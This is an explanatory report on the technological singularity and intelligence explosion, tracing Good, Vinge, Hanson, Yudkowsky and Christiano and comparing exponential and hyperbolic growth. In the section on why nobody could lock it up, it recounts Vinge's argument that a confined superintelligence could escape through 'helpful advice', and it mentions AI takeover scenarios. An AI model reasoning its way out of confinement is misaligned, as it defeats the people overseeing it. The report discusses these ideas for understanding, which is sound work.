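# AI, robots and the technological singularity: what could trigger an intelligence explosion

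## What do "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point beyond which technology changes the world faster than people can predict or control. Most writers on the subject expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it. In their scenario, someone builds an AI system that is better than its makers at designing AI systems. That system designs a better one, and so on, and human intelligence soon falls far behind. This runaway process is called an intelligence explosion. The idea took shape between 1958 and 1983, when no computer could have started such a process, and for decades mostly science fiction writers and futurists discussed it. By 2026, economists were testing models of the process against data, and the heads of some large AI companies were announcing that the singularity had arrived.

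People who have announced the singularity do not always make clear what they mean. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and also that the change was "one crazy exponential" without a decisive tipping point. An exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense, because its value is finite at every date, however steep it gets.

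### Where a formula breaks down

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or goes to infinity. A common example is 1/x at x = 0. As x shrinks towards zero through positive numbers, 1/x grows without limit. It equals 10 at x = 0.1, 1,000 at x = 0.001 and a million at x = one millionth. At zero it has no value, and no sensible one can be assigned, because 1/x falls towards minus infinity when x approaches zero through negative numbers.

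All of this describes the formula, which can break down even where nothing unusual happens in the world. For example, if we treat a planet as a single point of mass, Newton's law gives an infinite gravitational pull at that point. A real planet's mass fills its whole volume, and at the centre the pulls from all sides cancel to zero, so the infinity only shows that the simplification fails there.

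The same thing happens in the physics of black holes. The SF Encyclopedia, a reference work on science fiction, covers both senses in its entry. It explains that models of a black hole squeeze its whole mass into a vanishingly small volume, so the attraction at close range approaches infinity and the equations stop giving meaningful results. Nothing within a certain distance of a black hole, not even light, can escape, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there. Strictly speaking, the horizon, which is the boundary at that distance, blocks the view, and the singularity lies hidden behind it.

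Writers on technology adopted both ideas, a quantity that becomes infinite and a limit beyond which people cannot see ahead, and have often treated them as one. But the first claim requires a growth formula that contains an infinity, while the second requires only a reason to think that people could not foresee what comes next.

### An obituary, 1958

The earliest known use of "singularity" in a discussion of technology is in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing and died in 1957. In one sentence, Ulam, a friend of von Neumann, recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. These seemed, he wrote, to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

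People have based a great deal on that sentence, though it doesn't mention thinking machines. It leaves unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity", and it claims only that progress gives the *appearance* of approaching such a point. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. Near an essential singularity, a function of complex numbers behaves less regularly than 1/x does near zero. It neither settles down nor heads steadily for infinity, and it comes as close as you like to every value. Both men knew the term, but it is unclear whether either meant it literally.

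Vinge (1993) took von Neumann to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect", in *Technological Singularity*, an essay that did much to spread the idea. Von Neumann's wording seems to support that reading. His remark also deserves some caution as a forecast. Ulam found his friend's predictions about the Second World War amazingly accurate, but von Neumann then thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately, and it did not come.

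Von Neumann did have ideas about machines that make better machines, but he developed them in his work on automata. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his argument that there is a critical level of complexity. A machine below that level can only build machines simpler than itself, but above it the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. He never defined complexity precisely, and he was thinking about self-reproduction, in animals as well as machines. Ulam's obituary of him mentions the automata theory as work that illness cut short, but doesn't connect it with the singularity.

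### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The connection between clever machines and a runaway came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. He lectured at an IBM laboratory in New York State in December 1958. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is mostly about nerve cells and an early kind of artificial neural network. At the end, Good argued that once a machine is good enough, at a price of perhaps $100 million, its owners can set it to designing a better one. At this point, he wrote, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and that nobody would need to work. He thought the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing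 was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it came near a critical size. If so, "a very short transition period" would separate a world with no very good machines from a world with a great many. He therefore favoured research that simulated intelligence on ordinary computers, since it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. This transition, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, is now called *takeoff*, and people describe it by its speed and by whether it is continuous.

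The most widely quoted version came six years later, when *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

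Given the definition, it follows that the machine would be a better designer than any human. An explosion does not follow, because the definition doesn't specify how much better each new machine would be or how long each round would take. The argument is therefore only partly the "simple and elegant proof" that an article on Gizmodo calls it. Suppose a machine that scores 100 on some scale designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, then 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better successor, but the scores never pass 120. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also object to the word "unquestionably", because there may be no explosion if improvements get harder to find or if some other input holds the process up.

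Good's idea is now called *superintelligence*, an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. His own standard was stricter because it covered every task. But the argument only requires a system to be better than humans at designing AI, and such a system could in principle still be poor at law or cooking.

Good's paper is more hopeful than its reputation. He opens by claiming that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Without that docility, people would own a machine far cleverer than themselves, with no assurance about whose purposes it served. Good had no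 method for securing docility, and he did not think he could guess how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He did not call this a singularity, but his paper already contains the idea that people cannot predict what happens after such machines arrive.

### Vinge's column, 1983

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces these lines. Vinge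 called the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list on his website.

Vinge's complaint was partly professional. He thought the singularity already troubled a number of science fiction writers because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. An author who wants to write about starships has to take the story past the point when something smarter than the author takes charge of events.

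So he chose the black hole comparison for the wall, and the infinity hardly mattered. In a later remark on Elon University's website, he said the reason for the name is "that things are completely unknowable beyond that point". He described his own claim there as very narrow: if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is a small step to machines that are smarter, and that ends the human era. One can accept this claim without believing that any curve goes to infinity. The word "completely" is open to doubt, since physicists can say a fair amount about black holes.

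### End state, process and mechanism

After Vinge, the distinction between the two terms blurred. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper from the same organisation by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treats "the Singularity" as the name that later authors gave to Good's explosion. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's definition of "singularity" covers radical social change from technology, AI outpacing human intelligence, and the transition to "posthumanity".

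Zhang and colleagues separate the terms more usefully, with the singularity as the hypothesised end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and *recursive self-improvement* as the mechanism that drives the process. The distinction matters because any of these can occur without the others. Engineers have used computers to help design the next computers for decades, which is a loop of improvement without an explosion. The progress that Ulam and von Neumann discussed might have ended in a singularity without AI. If Good's machine were docile, people could keep control during an explosion, although they might still be unable to predict what was coming.

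Recursive self-improvement is the hardest of these terms to define. Cunningham and colleagues think it may have originated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who popularised it from 2001 onwards, and they complain that people use it inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in human history. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 definition by Favaro and Clark, who reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Others care mainly about whether the feedback produces acceleration, with or without human involvement.

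Zhang and colleagues distinguish kinds of self-improvement by what gets better. A computer virus that rewrites its own code to escape detection modifies itself but does not become more capable. A program that searches for better neural network designs produces improvements, but its search procedure stays the same and the gains diminish. In the strong form, the system also gets better at improving itself, and they judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached that stage. From here on, recursive self-improvement means a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. This definition allows for human help and does not require the gains to keep growing.

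### How fast counts as an explosion?

Authors also define "intelligence explosion" differently, so two people can disagree about whether one will happen simply because they mean different things by it. Muehlhauser and Salamon require only that human-level AI lead "fairly rapidly" to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole. Zhang and colleagues likewise mean a runaway process driven by positive feedback. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for the case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Capabilities would then grow without limit as a particular date approached, as 1/x does when x approaches zero.

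They use a separate term, *self-sustaining acceleration*, for anything milder. It means that AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress by themselves, without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power for training. The acceleration may be temporary, since the feedback could weaken as some input runs short.

Suppose AI systems doubled some agreed measure of their own capability ten times in one year, a rise of about a thousandfold, and then stalled for lack of chips and electricity. Muehlhauser and Salamon would surely call that an intelligence explosion if the systems ended up far enough beyond human ability. It would not meet the stricter definition, because the measure stayed finite. An economist using that definition can therefore deny that an intelligence explosion is possible and still expect AI to bring the most disruptive year in history.

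From here on, this report uses "intelligence explosion" in the wider sense, to mean a rapid rise in machine capability that comes from AI improving AI, whether or not anything tends to infinity. The narrow sense is exact, and it is the right test to apply to a model. But a real machine has only finite matter and energy, so a result of infinite capability could only mean that the formula no longer described reality, as with the point-sized planet.

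## What did Vinge argue?

Vinge sketched the argument in his *Omni* column and set it out in full ten years later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The essay is short and has no equations. Vinge argued mostly by analogy, and several of his conclusions depend on how well the analogies hold.

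### Four routes and a hardware trend

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and cleverer than any person. A large computer network and its users might wake up as one superhuman mind. The link between people and their computers might become so close that the users counted as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly.

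Vinge saw the number of routes as a reason for confidence, and in *The Technological Singularity* (2010), his notes for a conference talk, he still called it one of the strongest arguments that a singularity was likely. How much it adds depends on whether the routes can fail separately. Suppose each of the four has a 20% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If they all succeed or all fail together, it stays at 20%. Vinge's routes lie somewhere in between, because the first three, by his own account, depend largely on better computer hardware.

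Decades of steady improvement in computer hardware were also the main reason Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Predicting a date from hardware trends requires knowing how much computing power a human brain has, which nobody knew. Vinge reported that participants disagreed about this at an August 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. A minority thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single nerve cells do far more computing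 than people assume, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

If computing power doubles every two years, closing a thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings, or 20 years, and closing a ten-billionfold gap takes about 33 doublings, or 66 years. Counting from 1992, the smaller gap closes in 2012 and the larger one in 2058, long after Vinge's window. A computer as powerful as a brain would not automatically have a mind. Vinge expected many false starts with the software, so he thought the first self-aware machines would need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain.

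### Why progress would speed up

Vinge compared humans with animals. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests a variation by whether the creature lives or dies. Humans can imagine what would happen if they tried something, and reject a bad plan before trying it. Vinge thought this let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. They could also create more intelligent successors, on an even shorter time scale. Developments that people had expected to be a million years away would then probably come within the next century. He mentioned Greg Bear's story *Blood Music*, in which the major changes take hours.

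In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, including I. J. Good, to critique Vinge's ideas, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen people commented, not including Good. Vinge answered each of them, and a two-week discussion followed on the Extropians email list, where technological optimists gathered.

In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) objected to the speed of the change Vinge predicted. He read Vinge as saying that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors behind it, and thought history was evidence against this. For most of the last hundred thousand years, progress sped up greatly while human brains ran at the same speed. Over the last century, computers became vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress. Hanson accepted that our descendants might become unimaginable to us over a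 billion years, but complained that Vinge expected much the same within a few years of the first superhuman machines without offering any analysis to support it.

Hal Finney replied on the email list that computers might have to pass a threshold before they made much difference (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He argued that the world's total computing power was still small compared with its total brainpower, but would exceed it in a few decades. Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument and estimated that the economy would then double in perhaps two years. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes more than twenty years, so this would be a drastic change, but Hanson wasn't sure it was as fast as Vinge had in mind.

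Max More, a philosopher, questioned the assumptions that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI, and that everything would then change within hours, days or weeks. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence but have not made themselves much cleverer. He also argued that even a very fast thinker would have to wait for experiments, and would need money and other people's cooperation. Vinge replied that most people he met had more doubts about machines reaching human level than about them going further. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer More's objection. On speed, Vinge returned to his comparison with evolution, but added that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one.

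Ten years later, Vinge still took seriously the possibility of a hard takeoff, meaning one that takes only hours. He wrote *Signs of the Singularity* (Vinge, 2008) for *The Singularity* (2008), a special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In a passage that Gizmodo reprinted, he cited the rise of humans among the animals and malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet within minutes in 2003, as grounds for a hard takeoff. But Slammer only copied itself, so it shows how fast a finished program can spread, whereas a hard takeoff also needs better programs to appear at that speed.

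In *Singular Simplicity*, a hostile essay in the same special report, Nordmann (2008) objected that people arrive at the singularity by following exponential growth to its logical conclusion. This describes how Vinge arrived at his date better than how he argued for a runaway. Hanson, one of Vinge's sharpest critics, also wrote for the report. Like Vinge, he expected an upheaval, and he predicted a change in society more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, though he later said that his last draft had been more modest. He and Vinge disagreed mostly about how fast the change would come and why.

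### Why nobody could stop it or lock it up

Vinge wrote that if the technological singularity can happen, it will. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

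His only example of a ban comes from fiction, the prohibition on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. The argument works well against a country that stops alone. If all the leading countries stopped together, it would hold only if someone could carry on unnoticed, which depends on how much equipment the work takes and how easily people can hide it. Vinge did not discuss this. In 1998 he described how a race might unfold between two states pursuing military superintelligence, each convinced that whoever gets there first wins for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, until the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take very big risks. He thought that might cause human extinction.

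Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had suggested confining such machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He had little doubt that, over some years of their own time, the captives could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

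At that ratio, one minute for the masters is nearly two years for the prisoner. The prisoner would have plenty of time to plan, but would also wait a long time for answers and could learn about the masters only from what they let in. The escape depends on the masters acting on the prisoner's advice. They probably would, since people build such a machine to use its advice.

The alternative was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey. Vinge thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. Like the argument about bans, this one would be much weaker if all the leading developers accepted the same restrictions.

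### Making people cleverer

Vinge thought that people paid too little attention to what he called intelligence amplification, the use of computers and networks to increase human abilities. He thought this was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because the hardest problems of development have already been solved in humans. He saw every improvement in people's access to information as a small step along this route. He wrote that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

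Vinge suggested chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and ways to use a computer without sitting in front of it. He also wanted research on links between computers and nerves, since even a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke victims. The internet was developing faster than anything else on his list, and he thought it might bring on the singularity first.

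Vinge had also hoped to find a clearly safer route, but admitted that he hadn't. Amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite", and people have evolved to treat competition as deadly. A mind that engineers built from scratch might be kinder. By 2010 he thought that gradual amplification might let something like humanity guide events, but that sudden amplification would not be especially safe. He had also dropped biology as a separate route. His new list included "Digital Gaia", in which people put networked sensors and processors into themselves and everything they make.

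### If no singularity came

Vinge also considered what the world would look like if he was wrong. In the early 2000s, he wrote, improvements in computer hardware would slow because the design work would become too complex and people would fail to automate it. They would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". It would probably seem like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as Gunther Stent had predicted in a 1969 book.

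By 1998, Vinge thought software was the more likely obstacle. Half in jest, he proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. Under Murphy's Counterpoint, the effectiveness of the best possible software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so doubling the effectiveness would require squaring the power. Starting from 1,000 units of hardware power, the first doubling would require a million units and the second a trillion. Vinge did not claim that this was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of effectiveness.

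The joke did suggest a sign to watch for in how programmers built large systems. If they kept using deterministic methods, Vinge would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods to get the performance they wanted, he thought the singularity was probably on its way.

That sign has appeared. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. Engineers train them instead of writing them rule by rule, and have to discover how they behave largely by testing. This gets around at least part of the obstacle that worried Vinge, though there may be others. Vinge himself was uncertain. In the exchange with Finney and colleagues, he called it foolish to bet on the scenarios, but ranked a very hard takeoff through networks of many small processors first and no singularity at all second.

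### Does greater intelligence hide the future?

Vinge described the singularity as the point where people would have to discard their old models. He based this on a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a different kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever reach a single human insight. Strongly superhuman minds might copy or merge parts of themselves and share thoughts far faster than speech allows. He did not expect our ideas of good and evil to fit such minds, because those ideas assume separate, lasting individuals.

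Vinge remarked that the symposium's critics attacked this claim more often than any other. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans can, and so should be able to understand a more capable mind at least in general terms, if slowly. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics rule out some futures no matter how clever anyone becomes. Finney observed that even insects predict people well enough for their own purposes, since butterflies avoid some attempts to catch them by keeping away from large animals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that if people could know nothing about the aftermath, they would have no reason to try to steer the event.

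Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument and weakened his claim to one about forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He told several critics that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He also granted that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with extraordinarily good intuition beneath it. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", but he was also disappointed. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

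The milder claim is much easier to defend. If you play chess against someone far stronger, you can't predict each move, because if you could, you would play as well as they do. You can still predict that you will lose, because you know your opponent is trying to win. Nobody may know what a superintelligence is trying to do, so much of the difficulty in predicting the outcome comes from not knowing its aims. Bostrom similarly argued that people might foresee the broad outline of the aftermath from the values of whoever builds the machine. He allowed that this fails if the builders make a serious mistake and give it values they did not intend.

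Vinge forecast the singularity and also called it unforeseeable, but these claims conflict less than they seem to. He based his date on what people could observe beforehand, such as the hardware trend, and his doubts were about what would come afterwards. He also expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers involved. That is compatible with a 25-year window, just as seismologists can give the odds of a large earthquake over several decades without naming the day.

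Vinge's real inconsistency was that he said a good deal about what would follow the singularity. He wrote that the human era would end, that humanity might die out and that minds would merge. One might reasonably guess at such things if the future was merely hard to understand, but nobody could know them if it was completely unknowable. He cheerfully said that he liked to speculate, usually after admitting that he was in no position to do so.

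Michael Lorrey suggested on the email list that the singularity was a horizon that people would never reach, because they would see further as they became more intelligent. Vinge agreed that it would look that way to someone who became superhuman, but he kept the word "singularity" because the change might be too great for that person to remain the same person. He gave the example of an embryo growing into a child, a change he did not think "horizon" described well.

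### His forecast in late 2026

One of Vinge's two deadlines, thirty years from the symposium, passed in March 2023. In the body of the essay, he predicted that superhuman intelligence would be created by then, but none existed in the sense he used in 2010, of creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. In the opening, he predicted only that the means to create it would exist, and it is hard to prove that they did not.

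As of October 2026, Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has a little over four years left. AI systems now outperform people at many tasks, but nobody has shown one that meets his standard. Altman's announcement in July 2026 does not settle the matter, because he described a smooth exponential, whereas Vinge defined the event by superhuman intelligence.

Vinge did not change his predicted dates for the singularity when the period they covered began. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he called it "not at all a sure thing", but the most likely non-catastrophic future. He repeated the same dates in 2010. Asked whether people knew any more about what would follow the singularity, he said no, though he thought they might know more about what would lead up to it.

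By then he had found another analogy, the Cambrian explosion about half a billion years ago, when many kinds of complex animals appeared over millions of years. He thought minds might diversify as much within decades, unless the first to arrive blocked the rest.

Vinge never attached a probability to his predicted window, so it can't be scored exactly. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence had not arrived before 2031, and he will have been wrong if it hasn't. An earlier arrival would make him right about the date, but would not by itself show that a runaway intelligence explosion must follow.

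## How does accelerating progress differ from a discontinuous takeoff?

"Fast", "accelerating", "runaway" and "discontinuous" mean different things, though people who argue about takeoff often use them interchangeably. An airliner at cruising height is fast without accelerating, and a goods train leaving a station accelerates while it is still slow. The growth of mould on bread is runaway, in that it feeds further growth without outside help, but the mould takes days to cover a slice. A worker who gets one big pay rise and then none for ten years has had a discontinuity without acceleration or runaway growth.

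### Two growth laws

Exponential growth follows the equation dA/dt = gA, where A is the quantity that is growing, such as economic output or some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how quickly it rises, and g is a constant. People describe exponential growth as accelerating because A gains more each year in absolute terms. But the percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay constant. At a continuous 10% a year, A doubles about every seven years.

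Hyperbolic growth follows dA/dt = kA^(1+e), where k is a constant and e is greater than zero. The percentage growth rate is kA^e, which rises as A rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. If A starts at A0, it reaches infinity at t = 1/(e k A0^e). This time is the *finite-time singularity*, where the formula stops describing reality.

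If A0 = 1, k = 0.1 a year and e = 1, the singularity comes at 10 years. A doubles from 1 to 2 in 5 years, from 2 to 4 in 2.5 years, and from 4 to 8 in 1.25 years. The total time never passes 10 years, however many doublings follow. The table compares this hyperbola with an exponential that starts at the same 10% growth rate, and with another chosen afterwards to match the hyperbola at year 3.

| Year | Exponential, 10% a year | Hyperbolic | Exponential, 11.9% a year |
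|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.0 | 2.92 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 | 3.24 |

For the first three years, the fitted exponential stays within about 1.5% of the hyperbola, so someone whose measurements are off by a couple of percent could not tell the two curves apart. Yet at year 10 the hyperbola reaches infinity, while the exponential reaches about 3.3. A smaller e makes the curves even harder to distinguish. With e = 0.1, the singularity moves to year 100, and after ten years the hyperbola is only about 5% above the 10% exponential.

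*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes estimating the exponent directly, as the percentage by which improvement speeds up when capability rises by 1%. If the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed margin, capability reaches infinity at a finite date. In the example above, it is 2. But the test relies on growth rates, which are noisier than the measurements used to calculate them. The hyperbola grows by 11.1%, 12.5% and 14.3% in its first three years. If each measurement can be off by 2%, each growth rate can be off by about four percentage points, which is enough to hide the acceleration.

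Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can also outpace every exponential and still be finite at every date, so faster-than-exponential data would not prove that a singularity lay ahead. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects an actual infinity. People who use models that reach infinity usually think the models could fit a long stretch of the rise before some limit takes over.

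### What counts as a jump

A *discontinuity* is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. People often measure its size in years of progress at the previous rate. If the best score on a test has risen by 2 points a year for a decade, and a new system then adds 20 points, the jump equals ten years of progress. Such a jump can still be too small to matter. If clockmakers had been reducing a clock's error by a thousandth of a second each year, and one of them suddenly removed ten thousandths, that would also be a ten-year discontinuity, but it would make no difference in everyday use.

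Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on which trend you expected. The hyperbola in the table rises from 10 to 100 in less than eleven months. At 10% a year, a tenfold rise takes 23 years, so someone expecting that exponential growth would see a huge discontinuity, while someone who had identified the hyperbola would see the same trend continuing.

The AI safety centre CeSIA points out that a takeoff's continuity is separate from its speed, since a fast takeoff could follow a predictable path and a slow one could include surprising breakthroughs. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares a continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where the height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next but the slope is still steep. The essay reports Tom Davidson's estimate of a continuous but fast takeoff, in which AI takes about three years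 to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. He expects significantly superhuman systems within another year.

Writers disagree about what to call such a path. According to the research group AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days. By these definitions Davidson's takeoff is moderate, though many people would call it slow.

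Research can speed up greatly and still take a long time. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that make discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. A superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one with quick digital tests, and 8.9 times as fast with physical tests that took a hundred times as long. But even an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time for the physical task, compared with 9.4 for the digital one. The simulation assumes that intelligence can't shorten a test, so it doesn't show how fast real research could go.

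### Three schools

Much of the confusion about the singularity comes from mixing up different theories of it. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The core claim of *accelerating change* is that new technology speeds up further technological progress, so people who judge by the recent past expect too little change. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and that people can use them to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky named Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for charting such curves, as an advocate. Altman's phrase "one crazy exponential" also fits this view.

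The core claim of Vinge's *event horizon* school is that minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because you would have to be as clever as the minds that shape it.

Yudkowsky placed Good and himself in the *intelligence explosion* school. Its core claim is that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Capability would then rise rapidly to superintelligence before reaching any physical limit. Yudkowsky calls this "foom".

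The three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Moore's Law describes how fast human engineers improved chips. Someone who extends it to 2099 assumes that progress will keep to the old pace after machines have taken over the research, whereas the intelligence explosion school expects it to speed up enormously. The forecast also contradicts the event horizon school, which holds that nobody can forecast that period. Yudkowsky did not spell out how the event horizon and intelligence explosion schools conflict, but if nobody can predict what superhuman minds will do, nobody can know that they will keep improving themselves until they reach physical limits.

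Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about people who mash the different schools of thought about the singularity together into "Singularity paste". Doing so leads people to count evidence for one theory as evidence for another. A century of smooth exponential growth would be good evidence for accelerating change, but it would be little help in predicting whether a feedback loop will take off once machines do the research.

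### One project or the whole economy?

In late 2008 Yudkowsky defended his strong claim against Robin Hanson, who had organised the critique of Vinge ten years earlier. Their blog posts fill most of a 730-page book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which also includes a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate.

In a blog post, Haggstrom (2013) describes how far apart Hanson's and Yudkowsky's scenarios were. Hanson expected people to learn to copy human brains into software. He thought cheap copies of workers would then quickly transform the labour market and the whole economy. Yudkowsky gave more weight to an intelligence explosion that would take perhaps weeks, or even hours, to produce an AI able to take over the world.

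Both men expected drastic change, and much of their dispute was about where it would happen. If a project starts with a thousandth of the world's research ability and doubles its own ability every month while everyone else's stays the same, after ten months it matches the rest of the world combined. But if its methods spread as quickly as it discovers them, because it sells them or rivals copy them, everyone's ability doubles every month and the project still has a thousandth of the total. The project grows equally fast in both cases, but it comes to dominate everyone else only in the first.

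The dispute depends partly on what intelligence consists of. If it consists of many separate skills and tools, firms will develop different ones and trade them, which supports Hanson's view. If most of it depends on a few insights, one group could find them and get far ahead of the others, as Yudkowsky expected.

By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had contradicted Hanson's view and had been even more extreme than he himself had predicted, which he counted as his own error. He had in mind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the language model GPT-3. These systems are evidence against the idea that AI advances only by small steps in separate fields. They are much weaker evidence about foom, because people designed them and none of them built its own successor.

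### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also argued for a gradual takeoff, but on different grounds. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling.

A world economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, and one that doubles in one year grows 100%, compared with roughly 3% today. For a takeoff to count as slow, the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because any one-year doubling also falls within a four-year period in which output doubles.

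"Slow" is a misleading name for this kind of takeoff. If A in the worked example is world output, it doubles between years 2 and 6 and again between years 8 and 9, so the takeoff counts as slow even though the formula reaches infinity at year 10. Christiano's position is compatible with hyperbolic growth, as he says.

His main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would still transform the world. An AI that makes the economy grow by, say, 50% a year should therefore come before one that makes it grow by 100%, and he thought the gap was likely to be years. On this view, the world is already changing wildly when superintelligence arrives. He regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the pattern.

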